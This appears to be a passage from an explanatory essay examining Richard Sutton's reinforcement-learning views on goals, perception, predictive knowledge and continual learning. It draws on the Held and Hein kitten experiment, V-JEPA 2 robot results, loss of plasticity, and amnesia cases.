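A thermostat set to 20 degrees easily meets this demand, since it changes the temperature of the room. It does less well on Dennett's test. Assuming that it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees lets us predict that the heating will come on when someone opens a window in January, but so does knowing that a switch closes below 20 degrees. A person who wanted a warm room might also shut the window, which the thermostat can't do.

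Now take a program that reads air pressure and other measurements and puts out the chance of rain. If we assume that it is trying to be accurate, we can predict that it will usually raise the chance of rain when the pressure drops. The assumption works about as well as it did for the thermostat. But the program fails Sutton's test completely, because its forecast does nothing to the weather. (A human forecaster can at least send up a balloon to get better data.)

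Sutton's test must require more than influence, because forecasts also affect the world. When a traffic service predicts a jam, drivers choose other roads and the jam may never form. A program that learned only from old traffic records could not take this into account. One that learned from the results of its own published forecasts might learn to favour forecasts that make themselves true. It would then be choosing its outputs for their effects, which looks much more like having a goal.

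This suggests a stricter test, which is whether a system changes its behaviour when that behaviour stops producing the result. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. The room gets colder, so the switch stays closed and the air conditioner keeps running. The thermostat fails the test, as does the frozen robot in the maze, while a robot that keeps exploring and learning passes. But the test creates a problem for Sutton's view, because it makes the ability to adjust part of the meaning of "goal". Saying that a mind needs a goal and must also keep learning would then be partly redundant. Anyone who wants these to be two separate requirements needs a weaker test, and will probably have to accept that a thermostat has a goal.

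## What does perception contribute, and does it need action?

A thermostat can act on its latest reading alone, because the current temperature determines whether the heating should be on. In most tasks, the latest observation isn't enough. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, and a driver who has just checked the mirror has to remember the lorry behind while watching the road ahead. The robot in the T-shaped maze had the same problem at the junction, where it could no longer see the lamp.

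### Building the state

In Sutton's common model, perception solves this problem by updating the agent's state at every step:

new state = u(old state, last action, new observation)

Here u is whatever rule the agent uses to combine the three. The agent can't recover anything the rule drops. An Atari program that keeps only four frames can detect which way a ball is moving, but it has no record of an enemy that left the screen five frames ago.

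The formula includes the last action because what an observation means can depend on what the agent just did. If everything in a camera's picture shifts to the left, either the scene has moved or the camera has turned to the right. A robot crossing a dark room gets almost no useful observations, but it can still estimate where it is by adding up its own movements.

One well-understood kind of state is a belief, which gives a probability to each way the world might be. Suppose a robot has no idea whether a door is open, so it starts at 50 per cent. Its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the door is open or closed, and it reads "open". The chance that the door is open and the sensor reads "open" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance that the door is closed and the sensor reads "open" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. These are the only two ways to get this reading, so the robot's belief that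 the door is open becomes 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10), or 80 per cent.

If a second, independent reading also says "open", the robot repeats the calculation, starting from its updated probabilities. The figure for "open" is now 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the figure for "closed" is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the probability of "open" is 0.64/0.68, or about 94 per cent. Each "open" reading multiplies the odds of "open" by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 and then 16:1, and each "closed" reading divides them by four.

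This calculation holds only if the readings are independent. If the same glare on the lens produced both, the second adds no information and the belief should stay at 80 per cent. A robot that treats five such readings as independent will put the odds at 1,024 to 1, although they provide no more evidence than one reading.

Actions change the belief too. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure the door is open and pushes it, and a push opens a closed door half the time. Half of the remaining 20 per cent shifts from "closed" to "open", so the robot's belief that the door is open rises to 90 per cent before it takes another sensor reading.

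To do any of this, the robot needs the error rate of its sensor, the effect of a push and a list of the possibilities. Somebody usually has to supply all three. The list also grows quickly with the number of doors, since ten doors can be open or closed in 1,024 combinations.

The alternative is to learn a useful state without deciding in advance what it describes. In his lecture *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton calls this experiential state. He defines it as a summary of past experience that helps predict and control future experience, and he points out that the definition doesn't mention anything outside the agent. Such a state can be the changing activity of a neural network that feeds its output back into itself, or a set of predictions, such as the chance that the next reading will be "open".

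A learned state can hold the same information as a belief. As long as nobody touches the door, the robot could replace its belief with one number, its "open" readings minus its "closed" ones. At +2, the odds that the door is open are 4², or 16 to 1, so the robot can calculate the belief from the count. A network trained only to predict the sensor's next reading might learn this count even if nobody programmed in the concept of a door. But an engineer can read a belief directly and would have to work out what the network's numbers mean. A state learned for one set of predictions may also leave out information that a later task needs.

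### Knowledge as prediction

Sutton's lecture describes how artificial intelligence has gradually moved toward experience over seventy years. Most early programs had no experience. They might work out how to stack blocks into a tower, for example, but nothing moved the blocks. Researchers then began to build agents that sense and act, and later to express goals as reward. Sutton thinks two further steps are far from complete: defining state in terms of experience, and treating knowledge as prediction ("to know is to predict experience").

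Somebody else has to keep an entry like "the capital of France is Paris" correct in a robot's database, but the robot can check for itself whether its battery lasts another twenty minutes at this speed, as it predicted. Ordinary operation supplies the data for such checks, so the amount an agent can learn doesn't depend on how many labels people are willing to write. However, a robot that always stays away from the stairs will never test its predictions about falling down them.

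Sutton also makes a stronger claim. We get information about the world only through our senses and affect it only through our actions, so we know it only through experience. From this he concludes that everything we know about the world is a fact about our experience. (He excludes mathematics, which would be true in any world.)

The conclusion doesn't follow. We know about dinosaurs only through fossils, but our knowledge is about animals that died long before anyone could experience them. A defender could say that a belief about dinosaurs amounts to predictions of what we would see if we dug in certain places. But each prediction also depends on many other beliefs, such as beliefs about rocks and shovels, so when a prediction fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which belief to change.

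Sutton admits a great gap between knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and predicting that a certain pixel will be blue in three steps. He hopes to narrow it with predictions about whole ways of behaving, such as walking to the city centre and stopping on arrival. His case is stronger as engineering advice than as a claim about all knowledge, since a machine can use knowledge it can test even if some knowledge can't be put in that form.

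### Thousands of predictions at once

An ordinary value function predicts one thing, the agent's future reward. A general value function uses the same mathematics to predict the future sum of any signal, under any policy:

v(s) = expected value of C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …, starting in state s and following policy π

C is the signal, such as a light reading or the current in a motor. The discount γ controls how far ahead the prediction extends, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and may depend on the state. The prediction is conditional on the agent following the policy π, which may differ from its current behavior.

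For example, a robot might predict how many steps it could drive straight ahead before hitting something. The signal is 1 on every step, with no discounting, and the sum ends at the collision. If the prediction is 5 and falls to 4 after one step forward, the temporal-difference error is 1 + 4 − 5 = 0. If the wheels slip and the prediction is still 5 after the step, the error is +1, and the robot raises its estimate for the earlier state. Even if the robot mostly wanders, it gets some evidence whenever it happens to drive straight.

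Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) used this idea to build *Horde*, a system in which many small learners, called demons, share one robot's stream of experience. Each demon has its own signal, time span and policy, which can differ from the policy the robot is following. The demons learn in parallel, and each step takes a fixed amount of computing. On a wheeled robot with many sensors, the demons learned both long-term predictions and goal-directed behaviour from experience the robot had gathered while following other policies.

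Modayil, White and Sutton (2014) tried a simpler version on a larger scale in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*. Psychologists use "nexting" to describe how people and animals constantly predict what is about to happen to them. The robot followed the walls of a small pen by a fixed rule while it learned 2,160 predictions, covering 540 signals at four time spans. Each step lasted 0.1 seconds, so discounts of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875 gave spans of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. A laptop updated all the predictions at every step, each from about 6,000 features of the state, and most of the learning took place within 30 minutes.

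The experiment showed that a machine can learn many facts about its own experience in real time, without labels. But the facts were modest, and none extended much more than 8 seconds into the future. The robot also did not learn how to build its state, because the researchers had designed the features.

The robot did not need to control its own movements to get this result either. A second computer using the same learning rule on a recording of the sensor readings would have made the same predictions. To learn predictions about other policies, it would also need a record of the robot's actions, which the recording could include. In principle, then, a passenger who could see how the driver used the controls could learn what the driver learns from the same journey. But an agent that controls its movement can also choose what to learn about, for example by returning to a place it found confusing.

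### The kittens in the carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment with ten pairs of young kittens. As *Rediscovering Richard Held* describes, the kittens grew up in the dark except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten of each pair could walk, and its movements pulled the other around through a mechanical linkage. Both therefore received roughly the same visual stimulation, but only the walking kitten controlled it.

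Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens stretched out their paws to meet a surface, blinked at an approaching object and avoided the apparent drop of a visual cliff. The active kittens behaved normally, but the passive ones failed the tests. Held and Hein concluded that normal development of these visual skills depends on movements the animal makes itself.

*Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that the passive kittens may have had exactly the same visual experience as the active kittens without having learned to connect it to movement. In every test, the kitten had to respond with a movement, so one that saw the drop but didn't know what stepping forward would do might still have walked over it.

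Attention is another possible explanation, since an animal that is carried around has little reason to look where it is going. A later replication added a group of kittens that could control the automated movement of their own cart, which was meant to make them more attentive. But this also gave them control over what they saw, so if they did well, either attention or control could be the reason.

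"Passive" is also a matter of degree, because a kitten that can't walk can still move its eyes. Hein later proposed that eye movements provide an innate link between vision and movement, and that all visually guided movement depends on eye movements to develop. He also reported that kittens can't learn to guide a reaching paw by sight until they can guide their walking by sight.

The reinforcement-learning account can explain the carousel result without assuming that the passive kittens were blind to depth. They had plenty of data for predicting what they would see next, but none of it depended on their own steps, so they could not learn a transition model for walking.

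### Learning to see from video

A machine allows a cleaner test, because researchers can examine what it has learned to see without making it move. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having it predict them from the rest. An encoder network turned the video into lists of numbers called features, and a second network predicted the features of the hidden parts. Because the model predicted features rather than pixels, it could ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

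Sutton left open what signal should train an agent's perception, and this is one candidate. It needs no labels or reward, and the model never chooses an action.

To find out what the encoder had learned, Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a small classifier on its features, using labelled examples. One test, Something-Something v2, uses short clips of people handling objects, and a model usually has to follow the motion over several frames. V-JEPA 2 got 77.3 per cent right. Three leading encoders that had learned from still images scored between 49.9 and 55.4 per cent. Their training data also differed, so the gap isn't entirely due to learning from video. V-JEPA 2's training videos included clips from the same collection as the test, without the labels.

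In another test, V-JEPA 2 had to predict what a cook would do one second later. It scored 39.7, against 27.6 for the best earlier system, on a measure that gives credit when the right action is among the model's top five guesses. It did worse when it had to predict further ahead.

These results are strong evidence that a system can learn to recognise and anticipate movement without moving. They are weaker evidence that no action is needed at all, because the videos show people acting. Someone also chose where to point the camera, whereas an animal has to choose for itself where to look.

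### What the robot data added

At this stage, V-JEPA 2 could predict how a video might continue but not what would happen if a robot moved its arm to the left. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The videos showed both failures and successes. The researchers call these data unlabelled because they used no rewards or task descriptions. But the data did include the gripper's position, angle and opening in each frame, and the researchers treated the change in these measurements from one frame to the next as the action. The new predictor learned to predict the next frame's features from the earlier frames and the action, which makes it a transition model.

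The robot can plan with this model once a person gives it a picture of the goal. It considers 800 possible actions, predicts the features each would lead to, and compares those features with those of the goal picture. It then samples new actions around the best ones. After ten rounds, it carries out the best action, looks again and plans the next one. Each action takes about 16 seconds to plan.

Assran and colleagues tested the system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a system that imitates recorded robot behaviour. These are the average success rates:

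| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The pick-and-place figures come from trials in which the robot received two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, so it did not have to work out for itself that it should grasp the cup before moving it.

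There were about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, but the robot data linked commands to their consequences. Without that link, the system could not have compared one action with another. The passive kittens lacked the same kind of information.

But action data alone were not enough. The researchers also took Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, and trained it further on robot actions. In one laboratory it succeeded at 80 per cent of reaching tasks but none of the pick-and-place tasks. It generated predicted video so slowly that choosing an action took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates per round, so the comparison partly reflects how much computation each model needs. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of such models, reports a study that attributes the better results to the combination of action data and prediction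 in feature space. None of these comparisons removes only the video stage, so they can't show how much that stage contributed to the robot's success.

Later work suggests that better learning from passive video helps robots. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the training so that the visible parts of a clip also contributed to the signal, which encouraged the encoder to keep track of where things are. Grasping on a real robot improved by 20 percentage points over V-JEPA 2-AC. The score on Something-Something v2 rose only from 77.3 to 77.7, and the cooking score from 39.7 to 40.8, so tests of recognition can miss much of what a robot needs from perception. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained a video encoder by a different method and reported 89 per cent success when a robot's world model used it, compared with 66 per cent with V-JEPA 2's encoder.

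In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) enlarged the action-labelled part instead. They kept the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder frozen and trained predictors on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions from 12 kinds of robot, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. The largest predictor succeeded at 67 per cent of grasps, 50 per cent of lifts and 27 per cent of pick-and-place tasks. The pick-and-place rate is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but this robot received only a picture of the finished task and had to find the intermediate steps itself.

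In simulation, new abilities appeared as more computation was used for training. Moving the arm to a position came first, at around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Doing so while holding an object took about three times as many. Getting around an obstacle began to work at around 10²¹, and pushing an object toward a target only at around 10²². The pushing task is especially informative because the arm starts and finishes in the same place, so the model can succeed only if it predicts that the arm's movement will move the object.

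All of this is evidence against the idea that a learner must act for itself before it can see, or even before it can predict the effects of actions. Recordings of people operating robots were enough for a fair amount of both. But recordings can't provide information that is available only once the robot is in use. V-JEPA 2-AC is sensitive to camera position because the robot's base is often out of the picture, and the model then has trouble telling which direction in the image a command corresponds to. A robot could find out by moving its arm a little and watching, provided it could use the result to correct its model. The model's weights were already fixed when it was used on the robot, so the researchers tried different camera positions until they found one that worked.

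## Why should learning never stop?

Looking for a camera position that suited V-JEPA 2-AC was a reasonable fix for a robot arm in a laboratory. But Sutton and Javed think an agent in the outside world will keep meeting such problems no matter how much it has been trained, and so must keep learning for as long as it acts.

### The big world hypothesis

Their argument starts from the size of the world. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's page about a talk Javed gave at the University of Alberta, summarises the big world hypothesis as the claim that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the best value function or policy. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed added that even the two largest AI systems in the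 world could not model each other, since they would be equally complex. An agent therefore has to rely on severe approximations. The most useful approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to adjust its approximation as it reaches new parts.

A driver with room in the car for only one sheet of paper could carry a map of Canada that shows only the main highways, or a map of Edmonton that shows most of the streets. The city map is better in Edmonton, but the driver would have to redraw it after moving on to Calgary.

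The argument that learning should never stop depends mostly on the claim that the best approximation keeps changing, in ways that no fixed policy of practical size could handle. The need to approximate isn't enough by itself. A driver who never leaves Edmonton can use the same map for years, although it leaves out every pothole, and a driver with room for maps of every city needs only a rule for choosing one. The claim is very plausible for an agent that might go anywhere and do anything, but less plausible for a machine with one narrow job. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that most reinforcement-learning systems should continue to learn once they are in use, but makes an exception for a checkers program that already plays perfectly.

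They also explain why even a narrow job may change. A system that recommends videos alters its users' tastes, joints wear out, seasons pass, and the people in charge change their minds about what they want. Some situations also never came up in training. In one of their simulations, a controller that had stopped learning failed as friction built up in a pendulum's joint, while one that was still learning kept the pendulum under control. But an agent makes mistakes while it adjusts, and if the world changes faster than it can learn, it may do better with a cautious fixed policy.

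Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, called for artificial test worlds that would put an agent of any size in this position. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, tried to construct one mathematically. They treated the agent as a small part of the computation that runs its world, like a machine built from cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares that change by a simple rule. Because the agent is finite and its world is infinite, there are always behaviours it cannot produce.

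Lewandowski and colleagues also proved that such an agent does worse if it stops learning, but only if its goal is what they call interactivity. An agent with this goal seeks behaviour that it can predict by learning and could not have predicted otherwise. Its interactivity is zero once its predictions stop changing, so the goal itself requires the agent to keep learning. The proof does not cover agents with other goals, such as collecting pebbles.

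### Tracking in a world that stays the same

Continued learning can help even when nothing in the world changes. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, showed this with what they called the Black and White problem. An agent wanders at random around a ring of squares, with the black squares in one block and the white squares in another. Every so often it predicts the colour of the square it is on and then looks. The agent doesn't know where it is, and the only thing it can adjust is one number, w, which sets its predicted probability of white:

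y = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ)

Half the squares are white, so the best fixed prediction is 50 per cent. But the agent moves slowly, and the colour it last saw is usually the colour it will see next. Suppose there are ten squares of each colour, and at each moment the agent looks with probability one half and otherwise moves one square left or right. Two successive looks then agree about 94 per cent of the time. A learner can take advantage of this by changing w sharply after every look:

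new w = w + α(z − y)

Here z is 1 for white and 0 for black, and α is the step size. With α at 4 and w at 0, the predicted probability of white starts at 50 per cent. Seeing a white square raises w to 2 and the prediction to 88 per cent, and a second white square raises the prediction to 92 per cent. When the agent crosses into the black block, its first look cuts the prediction to 23 per cent, and its next look cuts it to 11 per cent. The agent makes one bad prediction at each border and mostly good ones elsewhere. If its step size had shrunk to zero, as it must for w to settle, the agent would have stayed at 50 per cent.

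In what Sutton and colleagues call tracking, the learner follows the best answer for its present surroundings and never converges on the best answer overall. They found that tracking also outperformed converging in Go on a small board. In a review of the paper, Juneja (2020) describes positions where the tracking program found the right move that the converging program missed, although both represented the board in the same way.

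However, a fixed rule would also solve the Black and White problem. An agent that always predicts the colour it last saw is right about 94 per cent of the time, and it only has to keep one colour in its state. The tracking learner's state does not hold that colour, so it uses w as its memory. The example is good evidence that an agent with a poor state gains from tracking, but a better state can sometimes replace tracking, and language models have a very large state.

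### What counts as stopping

It is hard to say when an agent has stopped learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines this relative to a chosen set of fixed policies, called a basis. For a neural network, the basis might be every policy the network could follow with fixed weights. An agent is learning if it behaves as if it were switching between these policies in response to its experience. It has stopped if, from some point on, it always behaves like the same one. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents for it ever stop learning.

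Abel and colleagues illustrated the definition with ten small grid worlds that differed in their walls and rewards. At every step, the current world had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being swapped for another, and the agent could not see which world it was in. Averaged over 250 runs, a learner with a constant step size of 0.1 got more reward than one whose step size shrank to zero. They call this result unsurprising, because a policy that is best in one world is no longer best after a switch.

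Whether an agent counts as a learner depends on the basis. The maze robot, for example, has a fixed rule that reverses the meaning of the lamp after each failure. If the basis contains only rules for responding to the lamp, the robot changes rules whenever somebody swaps the colours, so it is learning. If the basis also includes rules that take the last run's result into account, the robot has followed one of those rules all along and has learned nothing.

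Abel and colleagues prove that nearly every continual problem stops being continual under some other choice of basis, and they suspect that any definition of continual learning will have a similar weakness. They defend theirs by arguing that engineers don't choose a basis freely, because they know how large a network they can use and how they can train it. For a language model, the natural basis is the possible settings of its weights. Under that basis, a model with frozen weights has stopped learning, even if a long conversation completely changes its answers. Someone who thinks the conversation is what matters can reasonably object to that basis, and the disagreement can't be settled mathematically.

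### How networks fail on a stream

An engineer who simply leaves learning switched on will run into catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to the latest error and adjusts the weight to reduce it. This procedure does nothing to protect earlier knowledge. That rarely matters in ordinary training, because the examples are shuffled and the network keeps revisiting all the material. But an agent learns from events in the order they happen. If a robot spends a month on stairs and gets no practice with doors, what it learns about stairs may overwrite what it knew about doors. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on one example causes this forgetting, and that companies get around it by using large batches from many users.

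Loss of plasticity is a separate problem, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn new things, whether or not it remembers old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then moved on to a new pair. The later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones, but the network's accuracy on new pictures fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. That is about the accuracy of a linear model, which has no intermediate layers to learn features.

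In another sequence, the network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end the network did worse than one trained from scratch on the same pictures.

Part of the explanation is that units "die", meaning they get stuck at an output of zero. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its weights drift until the input is always negative, backpropagation stops changing them and the unit can't recover. Sutton gave Sequoia Capital a more general explanation, which is that networks start with varied, random weights and gradually lose that variety as they train.

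Continual backpropagation puts some of that variety back. The algorithm estimates how useful each unit is from the strength of its activity and the size of its outgoing weights. It occasionally replaces one of the least useful units with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's output, and the algorithm doesn't replace it for a while, which gives it time to become useful. Replacement is slow. At a rate of one in 10,000 units per step, a layer of 500 units gets one new unit every 20 steps. With continual backpropagation, the network kept its accuracy through the ImageNet sequence. Keeping the weights small and adding a little random noise to them also helped considerably.

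The ImageNet test measured how well the network learned each new task, not how well it remembered earlier ones, so it doesn't show that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting. The method might cause some forgetting, because it resets units that seem useless, and a unit needed only for tax returns could seem useless for most of the year.

### A step size for every weight

Sutton proposes to prevent forgetting by giving each weight its own step size, which the network also learns. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two weights. Many older predictions also depend on the first weight, but few depend on the second. On a new example, the sum is too low by 1. If both weights have a step size of 0.5, each rises by 0.5. This corrects the new prediction, but every older prediction that uses only the first weight is now off by 0.5. With step sizes of 0.05 and 0.95, the new prediction is just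 as good, and those older ones are off by only 0.05.

The network must learn which weights to protect. In IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992, a weight's step size grows when successive corrections point the same way, because that suggests they have been too small. It shrinks when the corrections keep reversing. Sutton and colleagues found that IDBD had a large long-term effect on the Black and White problem, but made little difference on a similar problem where the learner only had to converge.

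The Black and White learner has only one weight, so it is far from a language model. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" and that combining learned step sizes with continual backpropagation should produce far better continual learning, which he and Javed hope to achieve in the next couple of years. Javed doubts that anybody could start updating an existing model this way, because the new algorithms have to learn how to learn as they go. He would train a new model from scratch. The published experiments support the two methods on small problems, but combining them in a large model is still a plan.

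### Learning in context and taking notes

Language models can adapt a good deal without changing their weights. Patel pointed out to Sutton that a model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again with another. Sutton replied that such a model is never surprised in a meaningful sense, because nothing in it changes when something unexpected happens. Its weights do stay the same, but its state changes. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy, a good model will usually leave nuts out of its recipes for the rest of the conversation.

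Sutton had a better argument when he spoke to Sequoia Capital. Training the weights created and organised the model's concepts, and he wants that process to continue after the model goes into use. Javed gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because their way of walking relied on that sense, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet. They need that much practice even though anyone can understand the advice "watch your feet" in a second.

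Behdin and colleagues are less dismissive of context, and accept that it can work as a form of continual learning if we treat it as part of the agent's state. They consider it an open question whether a limited context lets a model explore properly and learn which of its actions deserve credit.

With external memory, a program saves notes from one conversation and puts the relevant ones into the model's context in later ones. New notes don't overwrite old ones, and the user can read and correct them, which is hardly possible with weights. But the program has to find the right note when it is needed, and the frozen weights must already be able to use it. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's address or the reason an earlier repair failed, but they would help much less with a skill like riding a bicycle.

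### Models that learn from their users

Sutton told Patel that learning during normal use requires some way to tell what was right, and that a language model in conversation has no way to do this because it has no goal. He told Sequoia Capital that such a model's weights never change while it runs. His interviewers responded with the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and has a reward because users accept or ignore each suggestion.

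According to Behdin and colleagues, Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases an updated model, collects users' reactions to it and trains the next one on them. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. The cycles are short because the training method needs reactions to the current model, and reactions to an older version soon become misleading. The reward can also teach the model when to suggest nothing. Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for an ignored one and 0 for no suggestion. Making a suggestion then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above one in four. Cursor reported that its model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that the acceptance rate rose by 28 per cent.

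These are Cursor's own figures, and they don't include a comparison with a model it froze halfway through. They suggest that learning from users helps, but not that it must continue indefinitely.

The ride-hailing company Lyft made a more careful comparison. Its system for matching drivers with passengers has learned from the results of its own matches since 2021. Each match moves a driver across the city, so the system changes the problem it has to solve. Before using the system worldwide, Lyft measured its effect by alternating between it and another policy in live operation. Behdin and colleagues report that the learning system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue and allowed drivers to complete millions more rides, though these figures also come from the company.

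Javed accepts Cursor Tab as a case of continual learning but thinks it could be much better. He wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other users over what it learns. Behdin and colleagues object to periodic retraining because people usually decide when a model needs updating, so its performance declines until someone intervenes. They would let the agent decide. But retraining in batches lets engineers test each version before release, an advantage they give too little weight. An agent that changes with every step may behave differently an hour after passing its tests. They answer, correctly, that a frozen policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes. That is a reason to update the policy, but it doesn't justify updating it without a check.

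Learning from one user requires small updates that don't damage the rest of the model. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) made progress on this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their model had a large table of memory slots and used only a few of them for any piece of text. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that the new text used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on a separate set of general questions then fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when they taught it the same facts by adjusting all of its weights. In effect, most of the weights had a step size of zero, much as Sutton recommends, although the researchers designed the rule for choosing which weights to change.

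### Simulated worlds and synthetic data

Another way to avoid learning after deployment is to teach the system everything important beforehand. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which programs generate, and train robots and cars in simulators. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data is "just a big mistake". He said any simulation is tiny compared with the world and will be wrong about things that matter, such as the wear in a robot's motors. He added that he couldn't use one to find out what the person across the table is thinking.

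Javed objects that people have to decide which synthetic data are useful. If you want a drone that navigates by echolocation, you first need experts who know what data to generate, whereas a drone that learns from its own flights doesn't have to wait for them. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, suggested that the training results could decide which data help, and mentioned self-driving cars that learn mostly in simulation. Javed replied that many engineers build those simulators and repair them whenever the cars behave differently on real roads. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator, so that it can correct the simulator when a prediction fails.

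A 2025 experiment supports Huang on one point by showing that researchers can select good synthetic data by its results, without an expert judging each item. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study notes, train on them and then answer questions without seeing the passage. The model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 39.7 per cent after training on the passage and its first attempts at notes. When the researchers then rewarded it for writing notes that led to better answers, its score rose to 47.0 per cent, slightly more than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. However, people still supplied the passages and questions, and as the model studied more passages in a row, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

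Simulation can also greatly reduce the need for real experience. Behdin and colleagues cite work on robot grasping in which simulation cut the number of real-world samples needed from 580,000 to 5,000. They stress that the method still needed some real data and that the robot stopped learning afterwards. But simulation can hardly be a mistake in general when it saves that much data.

The more ambitious hope is that simulators will improve until an agent can go straight from them into the world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same picture of reality. If that is right, training in generated worlds might eventually capture the process that produces the real one, and the agent would need no further training. But a robot that knew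 perfectly how doors work would still have to find out whether a particular door is locked today, and keep such facts somewhere. Its weights can stay fixed if its state has enough room for these facts, but if there are too many, or if using them takes practice, Sutton and Javed have the better case.

### A man who could not form new memories

In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, from both sides of his brain. Afterward, Molaison could remember new events for only a short time, and he didn't recognize people he had met many times since the surgery. But he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, and his IQ was 112 two years after the operation, compared with 104 before it. He was still intelligent, and a definition of intelligence that excluded him would be a bad one.

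He could still learn some things, though. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having tried it before. Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire reported in 2005 that two other people with severe amnesia had learned, over many weeks of trial and error, which object to choose from each of eight pairs. Healthy people needed only a few sessions. But when the researchers put all the objects together, the patients could not sort the right ones from the wrong ones. Sutton could fairly say that these patients kept the basic kind of learning that people share with other animals.

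So amnesia doesn't give us a mind with no learning at all, and we need an imaginary case. Suppose that for one minute nothing in a woman's brain can change permanently, but her thoughts still follow one another. If she is halfway through a long multiplication, she can finish it, because the intermediate results are in her state. She is surely still thinking, so learning at every moment can't be part of what "intelligent" means. A defender of the definition might require only that she was able to learn earlier, but a frozen language model also meets that condition, since it learned during training.

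The case for continual learning is much stronger as a claim about usefulness. Molaison reasoned well about whatever was in front of him, but he could not learn a new job or keep track of his affairs. He depended on other people's care until he died in 2008.

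## Do animals and children learn this way?

Henry Molaison got better at tracing a star in a mirror although nobody could tell his muscles what to do. Sutton thinks animals learn everything this way. He told Patel that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. He also said that supervised learning does not happen in nature, because animals see what follows an event and what their own actions lead to, but are never given examples of the action they should have taken.

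Sutton said in his interview with Sequoia Capital that nobody can give an animal the correct output to copy, because its output is the twitching of its muscles. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but the child has to work out how to pronounce the word. Javed added that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out, so nobody else knows the right movements for his body.

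It is hard to dispute that learners aren't shown the correct muscle movements. Even a teacher who guides a child's hand around a letter shows only the path of the hand, because the teacher's muscles are doing the work. But supervised learning requires only examples with the correct output, and that output can also be a word, a route or a way of preparing food. Other people supply correct examples of these all the time.

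### Juice, light and dopamine

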